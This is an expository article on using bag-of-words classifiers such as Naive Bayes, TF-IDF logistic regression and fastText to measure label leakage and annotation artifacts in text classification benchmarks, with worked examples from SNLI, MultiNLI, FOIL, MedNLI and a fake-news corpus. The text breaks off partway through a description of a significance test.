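# Bag-of-words baselines as tests of bias and difficulty in text classification benchmarks

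## How a bag-of-words model tests a benchmark

A bag-of-words model is a text classifier that receives only the words of a text and how often each one occurs, not their order. Naive Bayes is the oldest such model still in common use. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, trace it to 1961, when it was used to sort documents by subject.

Researchers now also use bag-of-words models to test benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of examples with known answers, and a model's score on it is meant to measure how well the model does some intended task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a news story is true. The score is evidence of that ability only if there is no easier way to get it. Often there is, because the people who write or collect the examples tend to leave patterns in them, called artifacts, that let a model predict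 the answer without doing the task. A bag-of-words model can't follow an argument or check a fact, so when it scores well, the words alone must be enough to get that score.

Published classifiers routinely score above 98% on one corpus of "fake and real news." In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) reached 99% accuracy on it with a plain word-count classifier, although an article's wording rarely shows whether the article is true. The real articles all came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The classifier had learned the difference in house style, with "said" and the names of weekdays marking the Reuters articles and "video" and "featured image" marking the fake ones. The same kind of classifier did hardly better than chance on short political claims from a different collection.

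### From text to counts

*Feature extraction*, in the manual for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, shows the procedure on four short sentences. The program gives each distinct word in the training texts its own column, and each text becomes a row of word counts. Nearly all the counts are zero, because a single text uses only a tiny part of the vocabulary. By default, the program lower-cases everything, drops punctuation and one-letter words, and ignores words absent from the training texts. "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" therefore get the same row, and no classifier that works from those rows can tell the statement from the question.

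Adding pairs of adjacent words (bigrams) as extra columns fixes this case, since only the question contains "is this". But bigrams can't link a negation to a verb five words later, and they make the vocabulary grow quickly. On some benchmarks they also help very little. On the news corpus, for example, they raised Verma's score from 0.980 to 0.981.

### From counts to a label

Naive Bayes picks the label under which the observed words are most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. Take an invented dataset of 100 contradictions and 100 entailments, that is, sentences that contradict an earlier sentence and sentences that follow from it. "Not" occurs in 30 of the contradictions and 5 of the entailments. A new sentence contains "not". If both labels are equally common to begin with, the probability of contradiction is

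0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.857

or about 86%. Now suppose the sentence also contains "outdoors", which occurs in 2 of the contradictions and 10 of the entailments. Naive Bayes multiplies the probabilities:

(0.30 × 0.02) / (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10) = 0.006 / 0.011 = 0.545

That is about 55%. "Not" favoured contradiction by six to one, "outdoors" favoured entailment by five to one, and the two nearly cancel.

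Multiplying like this is correct only if the words occur independently of one another within each class. Real language routinely violates this "naive" assumption. Where "New" and "York" always appear together, for example, the model counts one clue twice. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word has a weight (here +1.79 for "not" and −1.61 for "outdoors") and the classifier adds the weights up. Models that use such a weighted sum are called linear. They are practical for examining a benchmark because a researcher can print the weights and rank the words.

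The standard algorithm, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, estimates each probability as the word's share of all the words in a class, whereas the toy example used its share of sentences. They also add one to every count, because otherwise a single word that had never occurred with a label would make that label's probability zero, whatever else the text contained. For sentiment, they report that counting each word only once per text often helps.

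A second recipe reweights the counts before classifying. TF-IDF multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word:

idf(t) = ln((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1

Here n is the number of documents and df(t) is the number that contain the word t. In scikit-learn's worked example, there are six documents. A word found in all six has a factor of 1, and a word found in two has a factor of about 1.85. A document with three copies of the common word and one of the rarer word gets values of 3 and 1.85, which the program scales to 0.85 and 0.52 so that the row has length 1. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Unlike Naive Bayes, it fits all the weights at once, so two words that always occur together share the weight between them.

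The third model, fastText, came from Facebook's AI research group. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, gave each word a short learned vector, averaged the vectors of all the words in a text, and fed the average to a linear classifier. Averaging discards word order, just as counting does. Adding word pairs improved accuracy by 1 to 4% on their sentiment tests, and a pass through the training data took seconds, compared with minutes or hours for neural networks. FastText is a linear bag-of-words model, even though its learned vectors make it look like a small neural network. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) proves that any fastText classifier has an equivalent whose vectors have only as many dimensions as there are labels, and that the extra layer adds no accuracy.

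The information a model keeps from a text therefore depends mainly on the features and little on the classifier. All three models lose word order, but including word pairs recovers a little of it. Naive Bayes uses raw counts, so evidence accumulates in long texts, while the scaling in TF-IDF and the averaging in fastText remove much of the effect of length. Preprocessing usually removes line breaks, capitalization and punctuation. FastText hashes word pairs into a fixed number of bins, so different pairs can share a weight, which makes its weights harder to interpret.

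### Difficulty and leakage

In one kind of test, the model gets the full input, and its score estimates the benchmark's difficulty by measuring how well a classifier can do from words alone. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish classifier for harmful text from a pretrained neural network with 124 million parameters. They compared it with logistic regression trained on TF-IDF counts of words, word pairs and short strings of characters. They scored both by F1, averaged over five categories of harm. F1 combines precision (the share of a classifier's flags that are correct) with recall (the share of the texts it should flag that it does flag). On validation data, the network scored 0.911 and the logistic regression 0.868. They concluded that the task is largely a matter of vocabulary on text like the training data. This need not be a defect, since a slur is real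 evidence of hate speech.

In the other kind of test, the researcher removes a part of the input that the task requires from both the training and test examples, then trains a new model from scratch on what remains. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe these steps and call the result a partial-input baseline. In language inference, the label describes a relation between two sentences, so a model given only the second should do no better than chance. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% accuracy this way on SNLI, a large inference dataset, where always giving the most common label yields 34.3%. The excess is due to leakage, meaning that the remaining input contains clues to the label.

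Leakage can also raise a score on the full input, where it is harder to notice. The 20 Newsgroups collection, about 18,000 forum posts on 20 topics, comes with headers, signatures and quoted replies, and scikit-learn has an option to strip them because they can make the problem "too easy". A score on the raw posts reflects signatures as well as the topic words that belong to the task. In an extreme case from the news corpus, Verma discarded the articles and kept only a subject field from the metadata. The classifier still got every test example right, because no subject label occurs in both classes.

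### Chance level, AUC and the normalised score

Each of these scores needs to be compared with a floor. For accuracy, the floor is the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing or of always giving the most common label, whichever is higher. It is 50% with two equally common labels and 90% when nine in ten examples share a label. Other measures also have floors, which can be high. Górski and colleagues tested their classifier on a set of adversarial Polish prompts, 97% of which concern crime. A program that flags only crime, and does so on every input, scores 0.910 on this set in micro F1, the version of F1 that pools the decisions from all categories.

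AUC doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. The classifier puts three of the four possible pairs in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. But a classifier with a high AUC can still have a useless cutoff. Verma's classifier kept an AUC of 0.987 on unfamiliar topics, while about 30% of the articles it flagged as fake were real.

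To compare benchmarks with different floors, one can express the baseline's gain over chance as a share of the full model's gain:

normalised score = (baseline − chance) / (full model − chance)

If the chance level is 50%, a bag-of-words baseline scores 60% and the full model scores 90%, the baseline achieves 10 / 40, or 25%, of the full model's improvement over chance.

The baseline can reach 60% accuracy in at least two ways, so we can't conclude from it that the full model solves a quarter of its examples by a shortcut. The baseline may have a decisive clue in 20 of every 100 examples and guess on the other 80, getting 40 of those right. Or it may have a weak clue in every example that points to the correct label 60% of the time, in which case the shortcut doesn't solve any particular example.

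A partial-input baseline shows that part of the input contains information about the label, but not that a separate model trained on the whole input relies on that information, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) report that a partial model scored 70% on SNLI and a full model 91%. With chance at 34%, the normalised score is about 63%. Yet when they rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed, the full model mostly changed its answer to match.

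The denominator also varies between papers. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, Scherp, Diera and colleagues (2022) found that published accuracies for BERT, a pretrained network, differed by up to 13 points on the same data. Replacing 90% with 77% in the example above raises the normalised score from 25% to 37%, even though the benchmark and the baseline are unchanged.

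Another method uses no ratio and measures improvement over the baseline instead of over chance. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activations of small language models to predict how they would respond to a question. Kazei also tested four classifiers that had no access to the activations, including a TF-IDF model, and credited the activations only with the margin over the best of these four. For predicting whether one model, Qwen3-1.7B, would answer correctly, that margin was 2.4 points, which was within the noise.

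### A sound protocol

Word-count models take little compute. Verma's twenty linear experiments took about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor. But these models are easy to run carelessly, and a careless baseline can make a benchmark look easier or harder than it is.

Duplicate texts inflate the score when they appear in both the training and test sets, because a classifier can label them correctly from memory. Under a naive random split of the news corpus, 19.4% of the test articles also occurred word for word in training. Removing copies before splitting the data prevents this. Verma matched only identical strings and missed lightly edited versions of the same story, so the true overlap is probably larger and searching for near-duplicates is safer.

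The model must not use any information from the test set. The vocabulary and the document frequencies in TF-IDF, which people forget, must therefore come from the training texts alone. Settings like the penalty on large weights or the cutoff for flagging a text come from a separate validation set. The baseline should also get as much tuning as the model it is compared with, but Scherp and colleagues complain that it seldom does. Górski and colleagues found the same error in their own work. An apparent lead over a competing classifier in F1 averaged over the categories disappeared once they tuned the competitor's cutoffs too.

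A shuffled-label control checks the pipeline for errors. The researcher assigns the labels to the texts at random and reruns the whole pipeline, which should then perform at chance. Verma's control gave an AUC of 0.497, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The control will not reveal duplicates, because two copies of an article carry unrelated labels after shuffling, so the researcher still has to remove them separately.

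A baseline can also beat chance by luck, especially on a small test set. If it gets 60% on 50 test examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%, which includes the chance level of 50%. With 1,000 examples, the interval narrows to between 57% and 63%. For scores whose intervals have no simple formula, researchers use the bootstrap, which means redrawing the test set many times at random, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the score varies. Verma's 2,000 redraws put the F1 on the news corpus between 0.988 and 0.993. That estimate is very precise, but the score has little to do with truth, and resampling the same articles cannot correct for how they were collected.

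When the examples come from several sources, some sources should be kept out of training entirely, because a random split puts every source on both sides and the classifier can benefit from recognising them. The news corpus does not name the publishers of its fake articles, so Verma split it by subject category instead. Average precision, a measure of ranking that needs no cutoff, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Splitting by date barely changed it, presumably because house style had not changed in the two years or so that the articles cover. Validation data from the training sources cannot reveal such a fall. A small neural network in the same study had an F1 of 0.9995 on validation data and 0.26 on the held-out subjects. The strictest version of this test leaves out a whole dataset at a time.

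### Why the score is a lower bound

Suppose the protocol is in order and a baseline with the necessary part of the input hidden gets 60% where chance is 50%. There is then a definite rule, a list of words with weights, that reaches about 60% on this benchmark without the intended task. Any model that can represent the rule could do as well. A baseline at 50% establishes much less. It means that one family of rules, fitted in one way to one amount of data, found nothing. So the score bounds from below what a model could exploit, give or take sampling error, and sets no upper limit. (With the full input the same reasoning bounds what words can achieve, but some of that may be the task itself.)

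A stronger model can score considerably above the bound set by a bag-of-words model. On SNLI, with the first sentence hidden, Feng and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy from BERT, compared with the 67.0% that fastText had reached. When they gave BERT a single noun from the hidden sentence, a hint that looks useless to a human reader, accuracy rose to 74.6%.

A word-count model cannot detect some other patterns. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) reports a logistic regression that uses 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of punctuation and line breaks, and no information about which words a text contains. Its F1 in telling machine-written from human text, averaged over the two classes, was between 0.833 and 0.997, depending on the benchmark.

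## Guessing the label with half the input hidden: SNLI and FOIL

In natural language inference, the reader assumes that one sentence, the premise, is true and decides whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 such pairs. The premises are captions of Flickr photographs. For each caption, a crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online, had to write three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one definitely not true.

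One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that at least three people were on a loading dock; for neutral, that the woman was selling the sticks to provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she was not taking money for any of them. A second dataset, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs collected by the same procedure, but its premises cover ten genres, including fiction and letters. It has a "matched" test set from genres that also occur in the training data and a "mismatched" one from genres that don't.

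A high score without the premise is strong evidence that the hypotheses leak the label. With the full input, a word that predicts the label may be a legitimate part of the task, as a slur is in hate speech detection, but no word in a hypothesis is good evidence of a contradiction without the premise. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* that the premises should leak little or nothing, because each one is paired with a hypothesis of every label. But the wording of the hypotheses wasn't balanced across labels, and the workers who wrote them knew which label each one was for.

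A classifier might score slightly above chance without seeing the premise even on carefully made data, because vague sentences ("someone is outside") follow from more captions than specific ones do. A model could still use that vagueness to guess the label without reading the premise.

### The 2018 test

Gururangan and colleagues built a hypothesis-only baseline by training fastText on the words and word pairs of the hypotheses. The table compares its accuracy with the chance level and with the accuracy of DIIN, a neural network that compares the two sentences in detail and was the best of the three full models in their paper.

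| Test set | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | DIIN, both sentences | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 86.5% | 63% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% | 77.0% | 44% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 41% |

For SNLI, the normalised score is (67.0 − 34.3) / (86.5 − 34.3) = 32.7 / 52.2, or about 63%. The stronger models that Srikanth and Rudinger used four years later give almost the same ratio.

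The result doesn't depend on fastText. Gururangan and colleagues got similar accuracy from a logistic regression and from a neural inference model given only the hypothesis. Tan and colleagues used a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, and reached 64% on SNLI and 51% on mismatched MultiNLI, so reading in order gave no advantage. Neural hypothesis-only models seem to pick up much the same clues as word-count models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a logistic regression using single words and negations predicted, with over 78% accuracy, which hypotheses such a neural model would label with high confidence.

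Workers who have to write many sentences quickly tend to fall into routines that leave clues to the label, such as dropping details to get an entailment, adding a motive to get a neutral sentence, or inserting a "not" to get a contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged this with their worked example, which started from two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence mentioned animals outdoors, the neutral one had puppies running to catch a stick, and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in the finished dataset, and Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers.

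### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set in two. Examples that fastText had labelled correctly without the premise went into an "easy" set and the rest into a "hard" set. They trained three leading inference models on the full, unchanged training data and scored them on both parts. On SNLI, the accuracies were:

| Model | All examples | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
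| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The gaps were a little wider on MultiNLI, where DIIN scored 87.6% on the easy matched examples and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated their ability, though the split alone can't show how a model reached its answers.

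An example counts as "hard" here if one baseline, fastText, misclassified it, however much or little reasoning it takes. An "easy" example may contain no clue, since fastText can guess correctly. Suppose fastText had a sure clue in half of the examples and guessed among the three labels in the other half. It would score 50 + 50/3, or about 67%, which matches its actual score, and a quarter of the "easy" set would be lucky guesses.

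The hard set also contains clues. FastText gets every example in it wrong, by definition, which is much worse than guessing. In many of these examples the wording presumably points to the wrong label, as when "nobody" occurs in a sentence that follows from the premise. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) gives some support for this. With the premises replaced by uninformative ones, the pretrained network RoBERTa scored 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones. On the hard ones it scored below chance, whereas a model that found no clues there would have scored at chance.

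Gururangan and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that deleting the easy examples would repair the dataset. First, deletion can create a new, stronger artifact. If "no" occurs in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them are contradictions, deleting those 80 makes "no" a perfect sign that the label is *not* contradiction. Second, the easy examples contain inferences a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. Each example is correct on its own, and the fault is in the mixture, so Gururangan and colleagues would rather balance the clues across the labels than remove the examples that contain them.

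Tan and colleagues trained Naive Bayes on the word pairs in the hypotheses, deleted the training example whose label it predicted most confidently, updated the model and repeated this until a fifth of the training data was gone. They had to update the model because each deletion changes which pairs are informative, but with Naive Bayes this only requires subtracting the deleted example's counts. Hypothesis-only accuracy on the unchanged test set fell from 64% to 56%. Deleting a fifth of the examples at random lowered it to 59%, so most of the fall did not depend on which examples were deleted. The full model, ESIM, lost three points, and hypothesis-only accuracy was still far above chance.

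### FOIL: captions without the picture

The same test works when the hidden half is an image. In FOIL, a dataset of photo captions, a model is given a photograph and a caption and must classify the caption as genuine or as having one word replaced with a similar but wrong one, such as "cat" for "dog". The largest part of the dataset, with replaced nouns, has about 306,000 training captions and 151,000 test captions, half of them altered. Swapping one plausible noun for another still leaves a normal sentence, so a model should need the photograph to detect the change.

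In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) gave a small neural network the word counts of each FOIL caption, without the image. It was right 89.33% of the time, where chance is 50%. With only the image, accuracy was at chance, as expected. Adding a standard numerical summary of the image to the word counts lowered accuracy slightly, to 88.42%. Only adding a list of the objects in the image, with the number of each, raised it substantially, to 96.45%. People had scored 92.89% on the task, so the words alone came within four points of human accuracy.

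The FOIL paper had already reported a text-only check. Its recurrent network scored 55.62%, hardly better than guessing, so the text alone must have seemed to reveal little about the label. Madhyastha and colleagues trained the same type of network and it scored 85.07%, which showed that the first baseline had missed a pattern in the text.

To see which words mattered, Madhyastha and colleagues used an explanation method that varies the words of a text and measures how the prediction changes. In 96.56% of cases, the most important word was the one that had been swapped in. For example, one altered caption was "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes", and the classifier's decision depended on "ball". This result doesn't show why the swapped-in word is a clue. Perhaps the procedure inserted certain nouns much more often than people use them in captions. Or perhaps the wrong noun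 fits badly with the words around it, which this classifier could also learn because its hidden layers, unlike a linear model, can respond to combinations of words.

Madhyastha and colleagues found this bias only for nouns. They did not detect it in FOIL's captions with replaced verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, which were made by a somewhat different procedure. The bias may still exist there but be hard to detect, since altered captions are rare in these parts of the dataset (451 of about 31,000 test captions for adverbs) and leave a classifier little to learn from.

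Builders of image benchmarks now check for this routinely. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026), for example, discards implausible wrong captions and then balances the whole dataset, because some clues in the text, which it calls text-only biases, may survive the first step. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) removes the image for six open models and finds that accuracy on its simplest questions drops by 34 to 61 points. This drop shows that these models need the image, but it would be stronger evidence about the benchmark if a text-only classifier also failed after training on the questions.

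### Do experts leave fewer clues?

The problem also appears when specialists, rather than hurried crowd workers, write the hypotheses. Physicians wrote MedNLI's hypotheses, and its premises come from the medical histories of intensive-care patients. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained fastText on the hypotheses alone and got 62.6% on the test set, where chance is 33.3%. That is close to the SNLI result, although MedNLI has only about 11,000 training pairs.

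The physicians also followed patterns. For entailment, they often named a broader category, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. For a neutral sentence, they might suggest a cause, such as a drug overdose to explain a patient's altered mental state. For a contradiction, they tended to write that the patient was healthy. Of the pairs that fit this last pattern, 83.8% were contradictions, which is unsurprising because the premises describe people in intensive care.

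FastText was less accurate with both sentences (51%) than with the hypothesis alone (63%), probably because it received the two sentences as a single bag of words, with nothing to show which sentence each word came from. The premise words occur equally often with all three labels, so they only diluted the clues in the hypothesis. A researcher who had tested a bag-of-words model only on the full MedNLI input would have underestimated the leak.

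Herlihy and Rudinger also split the data into easy and difficult examples, but their method depends less on which examples a single classifier happens to get right. They repeatedly trained 64 logistic regressions on random parts of the data and treated an example as easy only if more than three quarters of the models tested on it got it right. On the difficult test examples that remained, hypothesis-only fastText scored 40%, close to the 37% from always guessing the most common label, whereas on the SNLI hard set it is always wrong.

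The Indonesian dataset *IndoNLI* allows a direct comparison of student and expert writers. Mahendra, Aji and colleagues (2021) had 27 computer science students write one part. Five of the researchers, all experienced in language processing, wrote a second part as a test set and tried to cover many kinds of inference, such as arithmetic, idioms and spatial reasoning. The best hypothesis-only model, a pretrained network called XLM-R, scored 59.8% on the students' test sentences and 46.0% on the experts'. Chance was 36.7% and 34.9%, and the full model scored 82.3% and 70.3%, so the hypothesis-only model achieved about 51% and 31% of the full model's gain over chance.

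The experts' sentences look cleaner, but the comparison favours them because Mahendra and colleagues trained only on student-written examples. The model learned the students' habits but could not learn the experts'. Mahendra and colleagues acknowledge that the expert set may contain other artifacts that the model missed. Training on part of the expert data would settle the question.

### When a language model writes the hypotheses

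By 2024, researchers had begun to replace crowd workers with language models, which are cheaper and faster. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023, the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training captions, which made 133,629 training pairs per model. Proebsting and Poliak then trained a Naive Bayes classifier on single words from each set of hypotheses, and tested every classifier on every set:

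| Trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowd workers (SNLI) | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 67% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-2 | 49% | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| Mistral | 45% | 61% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 51% | 69% | 69% | 92% |

The model-written data leaked far more than the original. When trained and tested on the same writer, Naive Bayes reached 80 to 92%, compared with 64% for the crowd workers. BERT reached 86 to 96%, compared with 72%. Bad labels don't explain this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI. GPT-4 therefore produced the most accurate labels of the four and also the ones that were easiest to guess. (They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.)

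Repetition explains much of why the label can be guessed from model-written hypotheses alone. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of the total. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a longer version of the study, a Naive Bayes classifier limited to the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each model-written set. On SNLI, a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label. SNLI's crowd workers had more varied writing habits than a single model, which repeats the same few habits thousands of times.

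A classifier trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored much higher on GPT-4's sentences (82%) than on new ones by crowd workers (64%). GPT-4 seems to have followed the same patterns as people, only more consistently. In the other direction, a classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences reached only 51% on SNLI, presumably because it had learned a narrower range of clues. Part of the overlap may come from the instructions, which were the same for people and models. "Catch" became typical of Llama-2's neutral sentences and "couch" of Mistral's contradictions, and both words appear in the instructions' example about the dogs.

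### Datasets built since then

Those three models are old, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) used the much newer GPT-5.2 and took many precautions. Their dataset tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures. For instance, one has to know that Golden Pillow is a variety of durian to see that someone who bought one at a Thai fruit stall did not buy bedding. The researchers prompted the model not to write contradictions by just adding "not", neutral sentences with "might" or "possibly", or hypotheses for the same premise that differed by more than four words. In a pilot study they still found words that went with particular labels, so they banned those words too.

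They then filtered the examples with a bag-of-words logistic regression and a pretrained inference model, DeBERTa, and kept only those that both models got wrong. Of 23,712 examples, 492 (about 2%) survived the first round. Two classifiers that guessed independently among three labels would both be wrong on about 44%. The low figure reflects more than artifacts, because DeBERTa sees both sentences and may have got many examples right by ordinary inference. Keeping only the examples that a bag-of-words model gets wrong also risks the reversed clues that Gururangan and colleagues warned of.

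A newly trained hypothesis-only classifier could detect such clues. Chomphooyod and colleagues instead gave the hypotheses to two large language models without training them on the dataset. The models' F1 was between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, and the researchers concluded that the dataset was robust against simple artifacts. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model that has never seen the dataset's labels can't have learned which clues go with them. The low score may not mean much either, since a model that always gives the same answer gets only about 17% on this measure when the labels are balanced. In the same paper, a rule based only on length, which labels the longest hypotheses as entailments and the shortest as neutral, scored 54% on the hard part of the dataset and 39% on the normal part. The researchers attribute the higher figure to a surplus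 of entailments in the hard part.

Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, did train such classifiers. Few hypotheses in their Hebrew dataset, HEntailment, were written to fit a given label. They turned existing questions and answers, summaries and paraphrases into entailments, made contradictions by editing a detail in an entailed sentence, and made neutral pairs by taking the hypothesis from a different document. Because that hypothesis was true of some other text, its wording reveals little about the label.

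Keinan and Tsarfaty trained each classifier on 1,900 hypotheses per label and tested it on 708 hypotheses, where chance accuracy was 33.3%. Logistic regression on TF-IDF counts scored 40.7% on HEntailment and 47.0% on HebNLI, a machine translation of MultiNLI into Hebrew. A pretrained network scored 42.4% and 57.8%. Evidently, classifiers can still use the clues in MultiNLI after translation. Both HEntailment scores are above chance by more than the 3.6-point margin of error, so that dataset also has a leak, though a small one. Keinan and Tsarfaty also point out that their scores are well below the 72% that Proebsting and Poliak reported for SNLI. This comparison is looser because the SNLI classifier had over twenty times as much training data.

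They also used the baseline while building the dataset. For each editing rule, they trained a classifier to tell the edited hypotheses from the entailed ones without the premise. When the rule was to negate the verb, the classifier scored 0.98 on one source, where chance is 0.50, and they dropped this rule and five others. For the rules they kept, the scores were between 0.52 and 0.71. One of these rules changes a year by one to nine. For example, a premise gives Israel's inflation rate for 1952 as 66%, and the edited hypothesis gives the same rate for 1949. Without the premise, nothing in the wording shows which year is right.

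## Finding the words that predict the label: SNLI and abusive tweets

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how much the wording of a dataset reveals about the label, but not which words are responsible. To find them, researchers score every word in the training set for its association with each label and examine the highest-scoring words. These salient words often show how people made the dataset. But different scores produce quite different lists, and no score can distinguish an artifact from a word that is relevant to the task.

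### Pointwise mutual information

The most common score is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) )

This equals log( p(label | word) / p(label) ), where p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. Proebsting and Poliak published such shares for a sample of SNLI hypotheses. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 84% are contradictions, compared with a third of all hypotheses. That is 2.52 times the overall share, so the PMI is 0.92 with natural logarithms. A score of 0 means no association, and with three equally common labels the highest possible score is ln 3, or 1.10.

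But a word can reach the maximum PMI by occurring just once. Suppose one word in SNLI occurs 5 times, always in contradictions, and has a PMI of 1.10. Another occurs 3,600 times, 40% of them in neutral hypotheses, and has a PMI of 0.18. The first word's association with contradiction may be due to chance, while the second word's association with neutral affects thousands of examples.

Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing, adding 100 to the count of every word with every label before computing the PMI. The rare word's counts of 5, 0 and 0 become 105, 100 and 100, its share falls from 100% to 34.4%, and its PMI drops to 0.03. If the common word's other occurrences are split evenly between the two remaining labels, its PMI falls only from 0.18 to 0.17, and it now ranks first. Adding 1 instead of 100 would leave the rare word far ahead, at 0.81, so the order of the list depends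 on a constant the researcher picks.

Another remedy is a frequency cutoff. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) used p(label | word) directly, left out words that occurred fewer than five times and ranked the rest by frequency, reasoning that a frequent word affects accuracy more. Their entailment list still includes a word much like the invented rare one, "opposing", which occurs five times, always in entailments.

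### What the SNLI lists contain

The entailment words in Gururangan and colleagues' list are mostly general ones, such as "outdoors", "instrument" and "animal". Workers apparently replaced "guitar" in a caption with "instrument" and "dog" with "animal". "Least" is also on the list, because "at least" replaces an exact number with a looser claim that is still true. Neutral hypotheses have modifiers and superlatives ("tall", "sad", "first", "favorite"), which add a plausible detail that the caption doesn't confirm. They also give reasons and purposes, so "because" is typical of them.

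The list for contradictions includes "nobody", "no", "sleeping", "cat" and "tv". Most of the captions describe people doing something, and Poliak and colleagues point out that a worker can contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is sleeping. Three of their top ten contradiction words concern sleep, and four more ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") refer to the absence of people or things. "Cat" is probably frequent because so many of the photographs show dogs. MultiNLI's premises aren't captions, and its entailment words are general in a different way ("some", "something", "various"). But "because" is again typical of neutral hypotheses, and "nothing" of contradictions.

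The example about two dogs in the instructions has some of the same features, including "outdoors", "couch" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, "couch" occurs in 477 hypotheses, 81% of which are contradictions. It is hard to say how much of this the example caused, because annotators given captions of outdoor photographs would write "outdoors" anyway, and moving the person to a couch is an obvious way to contradict a caption about someone in a field.

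"There" is a better clue to priming because it doesn't depend on what is in the photographs. The entailed sentence in the example begins with "There are". When Proebsting and Poliak gave the instructions to Mistral 7B, 99% of the 16,707 occurrences of "There" in its hypotheses were in entailments. They suggest that the model copied the word from the example. But "There are" is also a natural way to begin a vague statement, and only a rerun with a different example could show which explanation is right.

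No single word accounts for much of the leak in SNLI. Each of the top five contradiction words listed by Gururangan and colleagues occurs in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions, and they conclude that the workers used many different shortcuts. In GPT-4's version of the dataset, by contrast, "swimming" alone occurs in about a third of the contradictions.

A dataset can also leak its labels without having salient words. Poliak and colleagues tested ten inference datasets, including FN+, whose makers had replaced words in existing sentences with supposed paraphrases. Few frequent words in FN+ are strongly associated with a label, yet a neural hypothesis-only model scored 62.4% on the development set, compared with 56.8% for always choosing the most common label. They read 200 of the sentences and found that bad replacements had often made the false ones ungrammatical. Of the hypotheses the model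 correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. A list of single words can't show that a sentence is ungrammatical, because each word in it may be ordinary.

### A test that takes frequency into account

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the cutoffs and smoothing constants with a standard significance test. If a word had nothing to do with the label, its share p with a given label would differ from the expected share p0 only by chance. The test measures the difference in standard errors:

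z = (p − p0) / sqrt( p0(1 − p0) / n )

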